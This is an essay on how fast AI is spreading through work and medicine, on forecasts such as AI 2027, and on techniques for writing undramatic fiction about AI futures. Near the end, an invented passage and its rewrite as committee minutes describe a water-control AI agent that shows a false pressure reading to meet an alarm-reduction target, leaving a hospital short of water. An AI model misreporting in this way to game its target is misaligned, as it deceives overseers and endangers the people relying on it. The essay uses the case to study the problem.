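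If AI kept to this timetable, with ChatGPT's release corresponding to the opening of Pearl Street, its great decade would start around 2060. So far, AI has spread much faster than electricity did. Two years after ChatGPT's release, AI was assisting 4 percent of work hours, whereas electric motors took about 17 years to supply a similar share of factory power. The two shares measure different things, but the difference in speed is too large to ignore.

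### Reasons for a faster or slower spread

AI reaches people through phones and computers they already own, so it doesn't require new wiring as electricity did. Its price for a given capability is also falling far faster than the price of electricity did. Experience seems to increase use too, since people who have used AI for at least six months use it for more of their tasks. Bick and colleagues think that people make the effort to learn AI once and then benefit from it elsewhere. The longer-term users may simply be enthusiasts who started earlier, but the researchers also found signs that using AI at work leads people to use it at home.

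Unlike the dynamo, AI could help with its own installation. An agent can write the code that connects an old database to a new program, train the staff and answer their questions. If it could also make most of the decisions about old records that delayed the hypothetical tax office, even the slowest part of the job would take less time.

Liability and regulation already seem to be slowing the adoption of AI. Based on their tasks, 61 percent of medical secretaries would be expected to use AI, but only 16.8 percent do. The St. Louis Fed links such gaps to sensitive records, privacy rules and the cost of errors. Special education teachers have more freedom to decide how they work, and 70.9 percent of them use AI, about twice the predicted share. Even a willing regulator may proceed carefully, as Utah's prescribing pilot shows.

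Driverless taxis face all these obstacles, and companies must also build the vehicles. They made 0.27 percent of American ride-hailing trips in late 2024. LEAP's median expert expected that share to reach 20 percent by the end of 2030, while the median superforecaster expected 8 percent.

Electrification is therefore probably a poor guide to how fast people start using AI, but a much better guide to how fast large organisations redesign themselves. A factory owner in 1900 and a hospital director today both have buildings, contracts and experienced staff that suit the old way of working. New firms don't, and if they can quickly take customers from old ones, electrification may be a poor guide to the speed of redesign too.

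### Software and medicine

Programmers are among the fastest adopters. In computer and mathematical jobs, AI assisted 15.1 percent of work hours in the second quarter of 2026, up from 9.2 percent in late 2024. In healthcare support jobs, AI saved 1.0 percent of hours, less than half the average for all workers, according to Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*. The healthcare figure is noisy and has ranged from 0.4 to 1.8 percent over the past five quarters.

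Yet 27.6 percent of health care firms in the Census survey were using AI in early October, slightly above the average for all firms. The survey counts a clinic as an adopter if one manager drafts letters with AI, even if the nurses never use it. Only 10.4 percent of licensed practical nurses use AI in their jobs, compared with 85.4 percent of information security analysts.

Even before today's agents, AI gave programmers useful but moderate gains in controlled trials. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui et al., 2025) combined experiments at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company, which gave randomly chosen programmers an assistant that suggested code as they typed. Among 4,867 programmers, those with the assistant completed about 26 percent more tasks. That estimate is imprecise. The programmers METR studied, who were working on software they already knew very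 well, got slower with AI.

In medicine, a good tool may make no difference because of how doctors use it. Goh and colleagues, in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), gave a random half of 50 doctors access to GPT-4 while they worked on written cases. The doctors with GPT-4 scored 76 percent and the others 74 percent, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. Letting the AI decide alone might have produced better diagnoses on these cases, but a written test is not enough evidence for a hospital to do that.

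Stronger evidence can take years to gather, as a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening shows. Researchers randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, or to screening with AI support. Screening with AI support found 29 percent more cancers and cut the radiologists' reading work by 44 percent. The trial began in 2021, but the researchers had to wait two years after each woman's scan to count the cancers that screening had missed, and they published that result in early 2026. A software company can learn within days whether a new tool helps, and may have replaced it several times before a trial like this ends.

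Merali's experiment suggests that people limit the gains in office work too. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did tasks that took about 26 minutes, either with one of 13 AI models or without AI. Those with AI earned 81 percent more basic pay per minute. Each year of progress in the models cut the time for a task by 8 percent. At that rate, it would take about ten years to cut an hour's work to 26 minutes. Gains were much smaller on tasks that required several steps with other software, although participants had only a simple chatbot for these. Newer models produced better work on their own, but the work people did with them got no better, apparently because people stopped once the result was good enough.

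### Figures to look for by 2030

The thresholds in the table are judgement calls. The lower ones are mostly consistent with recent trends continuing, while the upper ones would be hard to reach unless firms had reorganised a great deal of work.

| American measure | Latest figure | Slow diffusion by the end of 2030 | Against slow diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work hours assisted by AI | 6.3% | Below 12% | Above 30% |
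| Work hours saved | 2.2% | Below 5% | Above 12% |
| Job tasks for which most people doing them use AI | Under 3% | Under 15% | Over 50% |
| Yearly productivity growth | 2.1% | Below 2.5% on average from 2027 | Above 4% on average from 2027 |
| Ride-hailing trips without a driver | 0.27% in late 2024 | Below 8% | Above 40% |
| White-collar jobs, compared with 2025 | No change, by definition | Anywhere from slightly fewer to 7% more | At least 10% fewer |

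LEAP's forecast that AI will assist with 18 percent of work hours in 2030 falls in between. At the present saving of 21 minutes per assisted hour, AI would save about 6 percent of all work hours that year. If people used that time productively, AI would add about one percentage point a year to productivity growth instead of 0.4, and total growth might rise from 2.1 to about 2.7 percent. Economists would notice that increase, but both sides could still interpret it as support for their view.

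Low figures would support Narayanan and Kapoor only if capability had kept rising. After a plateau or an investment bust, adoption could be slow because buyers had found AI disappointing. Several measures would also have to reach their upper thresholds to show that AI was causing rapid change, since a recession alone could destroy a tenth of white-collar jobs.

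## Why undramatic futures are hard to write

Slow diffusion would show up mostly in averages, such as the share of work hours that AI assists, and averages are hard to turn into scenes. Such difficulties may explain why undramatic AI futures are scarce. It may also be that few people who write about AI expect such a future.

### Belief or difficulty

Kokotajlo, Yudkowsky and Soares all wrote about futures they considered likely, which is enough to explain many of the best-known scenarios. But it doesn't explain why people who expect gradual change have written so little in reply. In 2021 the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris wanted someone to describe the world in each year up to an intelligence explosion, with figures for economic output. Shlegeris didn't know how to write a plausible version "for anything except a ridiculously fast takeoff", a remark Kokotajlo quoted in *What 2026 Looks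 Like*.

Shlegeris may have lacked a technique, or slow futures may not make sense. Kokotajlo thinks that writing a story can reveal when a future doesn't make sense. He told Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, that people sometimes try to spell out a future they had expected and find plot holes they can't fix. Anyone who thinks no middle outcome can last would expect gradual stories to fail in this way.

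Slow changes that have already happened are a better test, because disbelief can't explain why writers would neglect them. In *Slow Violence and the Environmentalism of the Poor* (2011), the literary scholar Rob Nixon found that writers do neglect them. By "slow violence" he means harm that happens gradually and out of sight, so people seldom think of it as violence. The United States carried out 67 nuclear tests in the Marshall Islands between 1946 and 1958, and well into the 1980s women there were giving birth to babies who lived only a few hours. In 2003 a New York Times editorial counted the people killed "during our dozen years" in Vietnam, which left out everyone who died later from Agent Orange, a poisonous chemical American forces had sprayed there.

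Nixon doesn't count stories, so his examples can't show how much of the scarcity of undramatic stories is due to the difficulty of writing them. He also thinks people overlook these harms for a reason unrelated to pace, which is that many of the victims are poor and live far from the news media's main audience. Still, his cases suggest that better forecasts alone wouldn't produce many more undramatic stories. The British officials who wrote Slow Burn didn't need a gripping plot, which may be partly why they could write about a quiet future.

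### Many causes and nobody in charge

In *Slow violence and environmental storytelling*, a Nieman Storyboard essay for journalists, Nixon says that slow environmental disasters "star nobody". He mentions the nitrates that drift from American farmland down the Mississippi and create a dead zone larger than New Jersey in the Gulf of Mexico. This story has no main character because the damage comes from many farmers, and each one's share is too small to matter.

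Often nobody decides the outcome either. In *AI 2027*, the fate of humanity depends on a committee's vote on whether to stop. In the tax-office scenario, managers stop hiring trainees and later close a half-empty branch. Each step looks reasonable when they take it, but together the steps deprive a small town's young people of their best chance of an office career.

The novelist Ursula K. Le Guin thought storytellers had always faced this problem. In *The Carrier Bag Theory of Fiction* (1986), she points out that early humans in warm regions got 65 to 80 percent of their food by gathering plants. But someone who picks wild oats all day has little to tell, while mammoth hunters come home with meat, ivory and a story about a hero. Her prehistory is partly playful, but it describes a familiar mismatch. The hunters' audience knew that most of its food came from plants and presumably still preferred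 stories about hunting.

Le Guin suggests instead thinking of a novel as a bag that holds people and things in relation to one another. It can contain conflict, but conflict needn't organise everything else, and the story needn't head straight for one outcome. She said a gripping story about gathering wild oats was hard to tell but not impossible, and noted that people have long told unheroic stories in folktales, jokes and novels. A novel of this kind could include a clerk, a software supplier and a family waiting for its money without making any of them responsible for the whole change.

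Critics disagree about whether a novel can be about a group. In 1988 John Updike complained that Abdelrahman Munif's *Cities of Salt*, about the arrival of the oil industry in an Arab kingdom, dealt with "men in the aggregate". The Indian novelist Amitav Ghosh later cited that review as evidence that literary taste had left writers badly prepared for climate change. *Protagonist Earth* (The New Atlantis, 2021) prints letters about Kim Stanley Robinson's *The Ministry for the Future*, a climate novel whose narrators include a carbon atom. The philosopher David Storey defends its use of a collective viewpoint. Phil Christman, who had reviewed the book, replies that fiction often portrays a group best through individuals, and that within months he could hardly remember whole sections of the novel.

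Christman is probably right about what readers remember. But a story that follows one person can misrepresent an average. A woman whose cancer is found early by AI and a graduate who can't get a first job may live in the same town in the same year, and a story about only one of them would mislead readers about the other.

### Small changes and moving backgrounds

Kevin Kelly, a founder of Wired magazine, coined the word "protopia" in 2011 for a future that improves slightly every year while creating new problems. He thinks a yearly gain of 1 or 2 percent is invisible except in retrospect, because a world that is 51 percent good is also 49 percent awful. At 1 percent a year, doubling would take about 70 years. A story covering five years would contain an improvement of about 5 percent, which one bad week in a character's life could easily hide.

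Kelly also argues that dystopias are easier to imagine because there are far more ways to break something than to get it right. That may explain why writers find failure easier than success, but not why they neglect mixtures of the two. If a country has ten institutions and each either copes with AI or fails, there is one combination in which they all cope, one in which they all fail, and 1,022 mixtures.

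Mixed futures are therefore the most numerous, which makes each one laborious to write. An author can describe human extinction in one sentence, but to describe a mixed future they have to decide what happens to schools, courts, hospitals and banks, and work out how each affects the rest. A reader who knows any one of these well may spot a mistake.

Ghosh has another explanation for fiction's trouble with climate change, which partly suggests that undramatic futures should be easy to write. In an extract from his book *The Great Derangement* (2016) on the Indian news site Scroll.in, he describes walking down a road he almost never used just before a tornado struck it. He tried for years to put a tornado in a novel but failed, because he would have found the scene contrived in anyone else's book. He thinks 19th-century novelists and geologists both came to see nature as moderate and orderly.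 Serious novels concentrated on everyday life, while improbable events ended up in fantasy, horror and science fiction.

If he is right, realist novelists already know how to make a future feel ordinary. Gradual change is harder for them. Wark (2017) explains in *On the Obsolescence of the Bourgeois Novel in the Anthropocene* that Ghosh thinks a novel's setting and period mark off a small, stable world in which the characters can act. In a slow AI future, the setting itself changes. Readers may not notice the change if it is too small, but if the author draws attention to it, the novel can start to sound like a planning document.

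Wark adds that audiences resist this kind of time. When Wark gave talks about the Anthropocene, the period in which humans have altered the whole planet, listeners quickly turned it into a story of catastrophe or apocalypse. Wark thinks the Anthropocene is neither gradual nor catastrophic. The same may be true of AI if its capabilities improve quickly while institutions change slowly.

### No ending and a short shelf life

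People ask each other where they were when the Berlin Wall fell. Ghosh wonders whether anyone will ever ask "Where were you at 400 ppm?", meaning when carbon dioxide reached 400 parts per million of the air. It is just as hard to imagine anyone remembering where they were when AI first assisted with a tenth of all work hours.

Without such a moment, an author has to choose an arbitrary place to stop. This affects the whole story, because most authors work backwards from the ending. Once an author knows that Agent-5 will take over, they can use each earlier scene to prepare for it and cut anything irrelevant. The tax-office scenario stops in 2040 only because that is a round number, so its author has no similar way to decide whether to include a price rise in 2037.

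Undramatic futures also date quickly. The day after Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*, he added a note that he had just learned chatbots in China already had 10 million active users. Any scenario can get such details wrong, but the mistakes do more damage to a story about ordinary life, which may have little else to offer. If *AI 2027* is wrong about an assistant's price, its readers can still worry about the takeover.

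### Does detail favour dramatic stories?

A scenario with many steps is less probable than any one of its steps, but readers often think it more probable. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called this mistake the conjunction fallacy in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). They tested for it among 115 people at a 1982 forecasting conference, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would completely suspend relations that year.

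The average estimate was 0.14 percent for the suspension alone and 0.47 percent for the invasion and suspension together. But the combination can't be more likely than the suspension alone, because the suspension happens whenever both events do. The invasion gave the analysts a reason for the suspension, which made it easier to believe.

Added detail can be persuasive without being as dramatic as an invasion. In another of their experiments, people considered what would happen if the tennis champion Björn Borg reached the 1981 Wimbledon final. Seventy-two percent thought he was more likely to lose the first set and win the match than to lose the first set. Borg had won the last five championships, so another win was an unexciting detail to add. Details seem to make a story more convincing when they supply a cause or match what people already expect.

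A detailed undramatic future should in principle benefit too, but *AI 2027* probably gains more because each event in it causes the next. The tax office's troubles have separate causes, such as an old database, a flood of appeals and a badly written contract. Readers also have a clear picture of machines taking over, from decades of films, but no such picture of a slightly better benefits system.

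Detail puts some readers off. Collier said that parts of *AI 2027* felt like science fiction to her, and many people saw this as a reason not to trust it. Tversky and Kahneman also found that people made the mistake much less often when they had to say how many cases out of 100 fitted each description. Someone reading a scenario could do the same by imagining 100 possible histories and estimating how many include each new step.

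### A year-by-year story without a climax

Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 Looks Like* for a workshop in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT's release. He described 2022, then wrote 2023 as if that description were correct, and continued this way to 2026. The piece has no hero or climax. It stops with people arguing about whether chatbots have feelings, and it became his most popular blog post.

It appealed to readers partly because they could check it. The table combines Kokotajlo's assessment, from Collier's interview, with Nardo's (2026) in *Forecasting alpha is running out* and Scott Alexander's on Astral Codex Ten.

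| Prediction from 2021 | Result |
|---|---|
| AI models write notes to themselves as they work, and later work in teams | Right |
| By 2023, AI earns enough to recover training costs within about a year | Right |
| AI assistants become useful for serious work in 2026 | Right |
| AI matches experts at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, in 2025 | Happened in 2022 |
| The US and China are fighting over chips by 2024 | US export limits came in 2022 |
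| New factories ease the chip shortage in 2024 | Wrong: the factories were late and the shortage got worse |
| AI propaganda becomes powerful and the internet splits into ideological territories | Mostly wrong |

The technical predictions did best. Kokotajlo told Collier that he had kept asking what the obvious next step would be, and that he was partly lucky with the exact years. He also extended a trend to predict politics. In 2021 many technology companies seemed to be using their moderation rules to favour the left, so he expected that they would use AI to do this more effectively and that their opponents would build a separate internet. Instead, some companies lost interest, others began to support Donald Trump, and Elon Musk bought Twitter.

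Political trends may be less reliable than technical ones because they give people a reason to reverse them. Companies that compete to build better models all push in roughly the same direction, but a company that favours one party annoys the other, which may win the next election. Political forecasts are also harder to check. Kokotajlo is still very unsure how much AI propaganda there is, because the people who run it don't publish their results.

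His social predictions were not all bad. He expected that AI would not visibly raise world economic growth by 2026, and he was about right. Predicting that something will stay much the same is often safer than predicting a vivid change, but it gives a writer less to describe.

The missing climax of *What 2026 Looks Like* is misleading, however. Kokotajlo later explained in a comment that his unfinished draft for 2027 contained an AI takeover, and that he stopped because he found the takeover "difficult and confusing" to write. Many readers who thought advanced AI was more than 20 years away had found the published part plausible without realising where it was going. Of twelve well-known endings, the published one is among only three in which people still run their institutions. Replacing it with the catastrophe Kokotajlo had in mind would raise the number of extreme endings from nine to ten.

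Authors can leave out a dramatic future, as well as a quiet one, because it is hard to write, so a calm ending is poor evidence of what an author believes. The post does show that readers will accept a story without a climax, although its first audience already cared a great deal about AI.

Its mixed record is a bigger problem for anyone writing about institutions. *AI 2027* has also done less well on politics. As Nardo points out, it predicted that China would centralise its AI laboratories by mid-2026, but DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete. Such errors matter less in a takeover story once the machines are in charge, but in a slow future people go on making the decisions, so the author depends throughout on the kind of prediction that Kokotajlo found hardest.

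Some claims about institutions are safer than others. A writer can be fairly confident that an office will work slowly if the law requires an official to decide every appeal. It is much harder to guess which scandal will lead parliament to change that law, or in what year.

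## Mundane science fiction and ways of writing ordinary life with AI

In the 2000s a small group of science fiction writers tried to get more stories about likely futures by banning the unlikely ones. They called the result mundane science fiction, meaning fiction that keeps to plausible technology and to life on or near Earth. In an interview that Jonathan Strahan quoted on his blog, Geoff Ryman, the novelist who started the movement, said "mundane" meant "of the world". Mundane stories didn't have to be dull, and could even be about a catastrophe.

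### The manifesto of 2004

At the Clarion writing workshop in 2002, Ryman noticed that writers whose work drew on real science were drifting away from science fiction. He recalled in Futurismic's *Geoff Ryman on the origins of Mundane SF* that he wanted to help them get published and ended up writing a manifesto based on what some of them had said. It came out in 2004, signed by Ryman and a class of anonymous students.

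Adams (2007), in *Interzone Goes Mundane*, quotes Ryman's short version of the rules, which forbids aliens, time travel, parallel universes, immortality, telepathy and anything faster than light. Ryman thought these inventions were powerful myths that might be drowning out other ideas.

Part of the case for mundane science fiction was moral. The British writer Julian Todd had complained that nobody was writing about oil or ecology, and that stories about flying to the stars implied people could use up this planet and move to another. According to Locus' *Geoff Ryman* (2006), an argument about method gradually won Ryman over. If a likely future gets little attention because it is less attractive than an unlikely one, a writer will probably find new material in the likely one.

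Ryman also thought far-fetched technology let writers avoid social change. In Locus' *Geoff Ryman* (2011), he complained that the television series *Battlestar Galactica* had people crossing the galaxy but kept fighter pilots and an ordinary military hierarchy.

The British magazine Interzone then planned a special issue, with Ryman as one of three guest editors. Sanford (2007), in *Mundane science fiction*, describes the submission form's longer checklist of banned inventions, which included nanobots, mind uploading and computer consciousness. A story about an AI with feelings would therefore not have qualified. But Ryman said that writers who thought a banned invention was inevitable could set a story before they expected it to arrive. By that rule, someone who expects superintelligence in 2028 can write a mundane story about 2027.

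### The objections and the Interzone issue

Rudy Rucker, a novelist and mathematician, replied that science fiction was closer to surrealism than to prediction. In *On Mundane SF*, Rucker (2007) also pointed out how much science changes, noting that a mundane writer in the year 1000 might have wanted everyone to write about alchemy, the plague and the papacy.

Todd answered in the comments with a story about the national museum in Bangkok. After four rooms he realised that every statue showed the Buddha in one of three postures. Devotees could no doubt see fine differences, but Todd wished a king had made artists carve something else for one week a year. He thought a lot of science fiction looked like those statues. Rucker called this the best defence of the movement he had seen, though he still preferred to write "escape literature" and to make new kinds of Buddha.

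Other writers worried about what science fiction would lose under the rules. Ian McDonald argued in the critical journal Vector that the genre gets much of its strength from myths, including the myth of AI made in our own image. Some of the banned myths can do harm, however. The novelist Nalo Hopkinson, whom the blog Mundane SF (2004) quoted, said that writers who use aliens to explore difference can make invisible the people who are already treated as different because of race, gender or sexuality.

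Rucker's point about the year 1000 is the most serious for AI. A rule that favours plausible technology in practice favours whatever seems plausible when the author is writing. A careful mundane writer in 2024 would have left major mathematical proofs by AI out of a story set in 2026, because AI researchers typically expected them decades later.

Interzone's mundane issue appeared in 2008 with seven stories. Niall Harrison, reviewing it in Vector's *Mundanezone*, thought the movement's position was reasonable but that the stories made a weak case for it. He thought several would have worked just as well on another planet, including his favorite, in which climate change has driven people into domed cities. He also noticed that many of the stories were about old people getting used to a changed world, and concluded that they were more about coming to terms with the future than about thinking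 it through.

By 2011 Ryman accepted that the movement might be over, though he noticed that some magazines had begun asking writers not to make space travel as easy as it is on television. The movement's rules listed what to leave out but gave writers much less help with holding a reader's attention.

### How Chiang keeps readers interested

Ted Chiang's novella *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* (2010) breaks Interzone's rule against conscious computers, but it is a better model for writing about ordinary life with AI than most of the stories in that issue. Ana Alvarado, a former zookeeper, takes a job at Blue Gamma, a company that breeds and sells digients, childlike AI pets that live in an online world called Data Earth. Great apes have almost died out in the wild, as the review in Strange Horizons mentions, and this affects the plot mainly by leaving Ana, a primate specialist, with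 little suitable work.

The digients sell well for a while. Then many owners get tired of the effort, and Blue Gamma closes. Ana keeps a digient called Jax, and her colleague Derek keeps two others. A few years later nearly everyone leaves Data Earth for a newer platform. Nobody has rewritten the digients' software to run there, so Jax and his friends are left in an almost empty world.

The digients are in danger because the conversion costs far more than their remaining owners can raise, not because anyone is attacking them. A company that sells virtual sexual partners offers to pay for it in exchange for copies of some digients. Ana considers another job that might help get the work funded, but the job would require her to take a drug that makes her feel attached to her employer's AIs. One of Derek's digients wants to accept the first company's offer, and Derek finally agrees, partly so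 that Ana won't take the drug. The novella ends with Jax's future still uncertain.

Each way out requires the characters to give up something they care about, so the reader has a reason to continue even though no scene is very dramatic. Gordon, in *Winsome Ghosts in the Machine*, describes the characters as trapped by the market emotionally as well as financially. Wolfe (2010), in *Gary K. Wolfe reviews Ted Chiang*, found commerce so central to the story that "products" could have replaced "objects" in its title.

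Attachment also helps a story show how its world changes. Chiang argues in Michigan Public's *Writer Ted Chiang on AI and grappling with big ideas* (2024) that new technology often makes people rethink things but doesn't automatically change their basic values, such as love for their children. Ana's concern for Jax stays much the same for more than a decade, so readers can see how much everything else has changed by how hard it has become to look after him.

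In *The Lifecycle of Software Objects*, Chiang makes routine software maintenance matter in the same way. Early on, a digient picks up a swear word, and an executive who only wants to protect a product orders a "rollback", which restores the digient to an earlier saved copy. Kara points out that this erases everything the digient has experienced since then.

Months of lessons and play have a similar effect. *The Everyday Life of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), an article in *Science Fiction Studies*, argues that experience and friendship build up slowly in these scenes until the characters can make choices that aren't simply economical. Derek's decision would make little sense without these scenes.

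The method has drawbacks. Publishers Weekly's review of *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* called covering so many years in a novella a harsh challenge, which Chiang met with sparse prose and hints. The novella also covers little of what AI does to schools, courts or most people's jobs. It shows what living with AI might feel like, but gives little help to a writer who wants to show a whole society changing.

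Its technical premise has held up only in part. In an interview for The Believer, James Yeh cited the novella's idea that it takes at least 20 years of steady effort to "make a useful person". Real AI became useful much faster and without a childhood. But the abandoned platform was a good guess. When OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o model in August 2025, so many attached users protested that the company restored it for paying customers within days.

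### Two other small-scale stories

Annalee Newitz's novella *Automatic Noodle* (2025) is a more recent example. Robots left behind in a San Francisco takeaway kitchen decide to run it as a noodle restaurant, and someone floods its page with fake bad reviews. California's war of independence has recently ended, and the robots need customers. The restaurant's rating creates suspense partly because readers know how much damage bad reviews can do. The book depicts ordinary life but not gradual change, since the war helps explain the city's poor condition.

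The narrator of "Talk is Cheap", Ryman's own contribution to the Interzone issue, is a cranky old man whose job is to visit real places and check whether their environmental conditions match the records. Harrison thought the story's world was richer, or at least denser, than any other in the issue, with water shortages, limited AI and self-heating paint in a few pages. The narrator's job gives him a reason to notice such things, so Ryman doesn't have to stop and explain them.

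### Design fiction and the future mundane

Designers can also avoid a plot by using design fiction, which presents objects, adverts, manuals or short films as if they came from an imagined future, so that people can react to that future as something they might have to live with. The design group Near Future Laboratory published *TBD Catalog*, a shopping catalogue from an ordinary near future. It contains 166 products and 62 classified ads and other advertisements, according to the group's *The Future Silicon Valley’s Billionaires Don’t Want You To See*.

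A good detail can imply a whole business. Near Future Laboratory's *Why Silicon Valley Hates TBD Catalog* mentions a car's soothing voice, leased for $3.99 a month, that warns the driver every 15 seconds that he has left the highway. A reader can infer that drivers rent features of their own cars and that the software treats a weekend drive off the highway as a mistake.

The designer Nick Foster adapted Ryman's idea in *The Future Mundane*, published by Core77. He was tired of corporate films in which smiling people touch spotless screens, and he made three suggestions.

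- Design for film extras, such as the man at the bus stop, because most customers will never save the world.
- Put new things among old ones. People keep furniture, cables and inherited tools, so a new screwdriver will probably end up in a box with much older ones.
- Let technology partly work. Foster's favourite example is a cereal box in the film *Minority Report* with a singing cartoon that won't stop, until the hero throws the box across the room.

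One reader thought it would have been darker, and probably more realistic, if the hero had ignored the box because he was used to it. The correction is useful because readers infer from a character's indifference that something has been normal for years, whereas they take irritation as a sign that it is new to him.

Foster tried the approach with students by filming a short story in a liquor shop. He chose the shop because it is full of technology that once seemed incredible, such as instant fire or a headache cure for under a dollar. Raven takes a similar interest in the ordinary systems that keep the lights on in *An Introduction to Infrastructure Fiction*.

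### Six techniques

Each technique below addresses one reason undramatic futures are hard to write. The examples are invented and all concern Pargeter Homes, a landlord with 4,000 flats, whose tenants report repairs to an AI agent.

When a change has no hero, a writer can follow one institution for long enough that readers start to care about it.

> In 2028 the repairs desk had nine people and a biscuit tin. In 2031 it had four people. By 2035 only Noreen was left, with the tin and a list of sixty tenants the agent put through to her because they shouted.

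Documents in a story can explain rules and averages that would sound like a lecture in dialogue. They work best when they are short and a character has to act on them.

> We have understood your request. By law, a person must read any request that mentions a child. The current wait for a person is 19 days. To continue without waiting, please delete the sentence about your son.

A story without a villain can get its conflict from a dispute over who should pay a bill. The characters may agree about every fact and still argue, and in doing so they reveal what each of them thought the AI was for.

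> The agent had sent the plumber to number 41 instead of number 14, and the ceiling at number 14 fell on a piano. The supplier's contract covered software, the insurer covered water, and Pargeter covered ceilings. Mr Lisle had four letters agreeing that it was a very good piano.

Skipping years makes slow change visible, but the writer then needs an object or habit that appears on both sides of the gap.

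> Yusuf rang the number on the lift door the week he moved in, and a man came. Eleven years later his daughter took the flat upstairs and asked him what the number was for.

A story about one character can misrepresent how most people fare, so it helps to follow several. A writer who thinks four tenants in five will be better off can follow five tenants and let one of them lose out. A harm that affects one tenant in a thousand is too rare to show in proportion with a cast of five, but one of them can read about it in a report.

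> The agent compared damp readings across the block and ordered new windows for three families before anyone was ill. The same morning it closed Mrs Pell's complaint. She had reported her mould four times in nearly the same words, and the agent had filed three of the reports as duplicates.

A gradual future has no natural ending, but people living through it still face many deadlines. A story about it can stop when someone has to make a decision and the reader knows the downsides of each choice.

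> The new contract was a third cheaper and did not include a desk. The chair asked for a show of hands. Noreen, who was taking the minutes, counted the people looking at her and the people looking at the clock.

### A dramatic passage rewritten

The following invented passage is written in the usual manner of an AI thriller.

> At 2.14 in the morning, the machine that ran the city's water began to report false readings. Ivy Tranter's screen showed the pressure at Barrow Hill as a perfect 4.0 bar, but on her phone people were screaming that their taps were dry. The machine had been told to keep the alarms down, and accurate readings set them off, so it had invented one, though no one had ordered it to. It controlled all 212 pumps. Below the hill, the hospital was already on its emergency tank. Ivy ran to the control room, broke the seal on the manual switch and pulled. For forty seconds nothing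 happened. Then the real pressure came up, 0.6 bar. She found out later that the machine had recorded everything in its log, which no one had ever read.

The next version takes place nine weeks later and keeps the same technical facts.

> Item 7, Barrow Hill. Mr Bhatt reported that from 2.14 a.m. on 3 March the control agent had displayed an estimated pressure of 4.0 bar when the measured pressure was 0.6. The agent runs all 212 pumps and has a target for reducing alarms. Its instructions do not mention estimates. It recorded the change in its log, which no one is assigned to read. Ms Tranter used the manual switch, which took 40 seconds. The hospital used its emergency tank and has sent us a bill for £18,400, which the supplier has referred to our insurer. Mrs Dunne asked whether the agent was running now. Mr Bhatt said yes, as there were no longer enough night staff to manage without it.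 The committee will review the alarm target in June.

The minutes make the causes easier to see. The company rewarded the agent for producing fewer alarms and assigned nobody to check how it did so. Both facts are also in the thriller, but a reader worrying about the hospital may not connect them. The minutes also continue past the rescue, and the most troubling new fact is that the company, unable to manage without the agent, has turned it back on.

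The minutes leave out the fear and any sense of what those 40 seconds were like. More seriously, they give a false pressure reading about as much weight as a car park. If AI systems that hide bad news are an early sign of something worse, the minutes bury the important fact, which the thriller states in its first sentence.

Neither version is neutral about the agent. "Lie" suggests that it meant to deceive, while "displayed an estimated pressure" makes the same act sound like a rounding error. The shared facts don't settle which description is fairer. A writer could keep that question open by having Mrs Dunne ask why the agent chose 4.0 and having nobody at the table know.

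### Judging the result

Elon Musk's proposal for the Hyperloop, a 760 mph passenger system between Los Angeles and San Francisco, came with a 57-page document full of practical details. Foster thought the details made it more believable but no more achievable, and nobody has built it. Writers who use these techniques should worry about the same problem, because details such as biscuit tins and insurance letters can make a calm future more believable without making it more achievable.

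Scenes of ordinary life can also make a future seem safe. Answering the objection that his approach leaves out great upheavals, Foster said that people would still have colds, jobs and breakfast whatever happened to the world. That is true, but people presumably also eat breakfast on the last day of the race ending in *AI 2027*, so readers can learn very little from ordinary life about how much danger the characters are in.

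An author can test for this by comparing their own estimate of the risk with the one readers take from the story. Suppose the author thinks that ten of every 100 futures that begin like the story would end in disaster by 2040. The author can fairly write about one of the other 90, but if readers finish the story thinking that only one in 100 would end in disaster, it has misled them, even if every detail is right. Including warning signs that would be present in all 100 futures, such as the log that nobody reads, would fix this.

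A comfortable narrator can show danger too. In Billie Aul's story for the Interzone issue, the narrator is a critic covering a nostalgic music festival while news bulletins show poor people gathering outside a wall around Manhattan. She sees no reason why people who can only do a robot's work should be entitled to a carbon footprint. When the crowd attacks the wall, she wonders what they thought they could accomplish. Harrison found the prose leaden, but the idea is good, because the narrator's calm makes the reader more uneasy.

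Dark fiction doesn't reliably work as a warning either. Bleecker (2025), a founder of Near Future Laboratory, thinks designers have used dystopian films as manuals, copying the look of the computers in *Minority Report* while ignoring the story's warning about control.

Writers can also ask whether each ordinary detail would survive better AI. A joke about an assistant that mishears people may be out of date before publication. The 19-day wait at Pargeter Homes would stay plausible for longer, because it comes from a law and a shortage of staff. If most of a story's delays depend on technical faults, the story describes a plateau in AI progress, even if its author didn't intend that.

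People who know the institution can catch other mistakes. A commenter on Foster's essay described a short film about daily life in 2038 in Marcoussis, a village south of Paris. The film came out of two years of discussions with hundreds of residents. A writer with less time could show the water company's minutes to a night engineer and ask what went wrong. If the engineer mentions the hospital's bill but not the false reading, the passage needs another draft.
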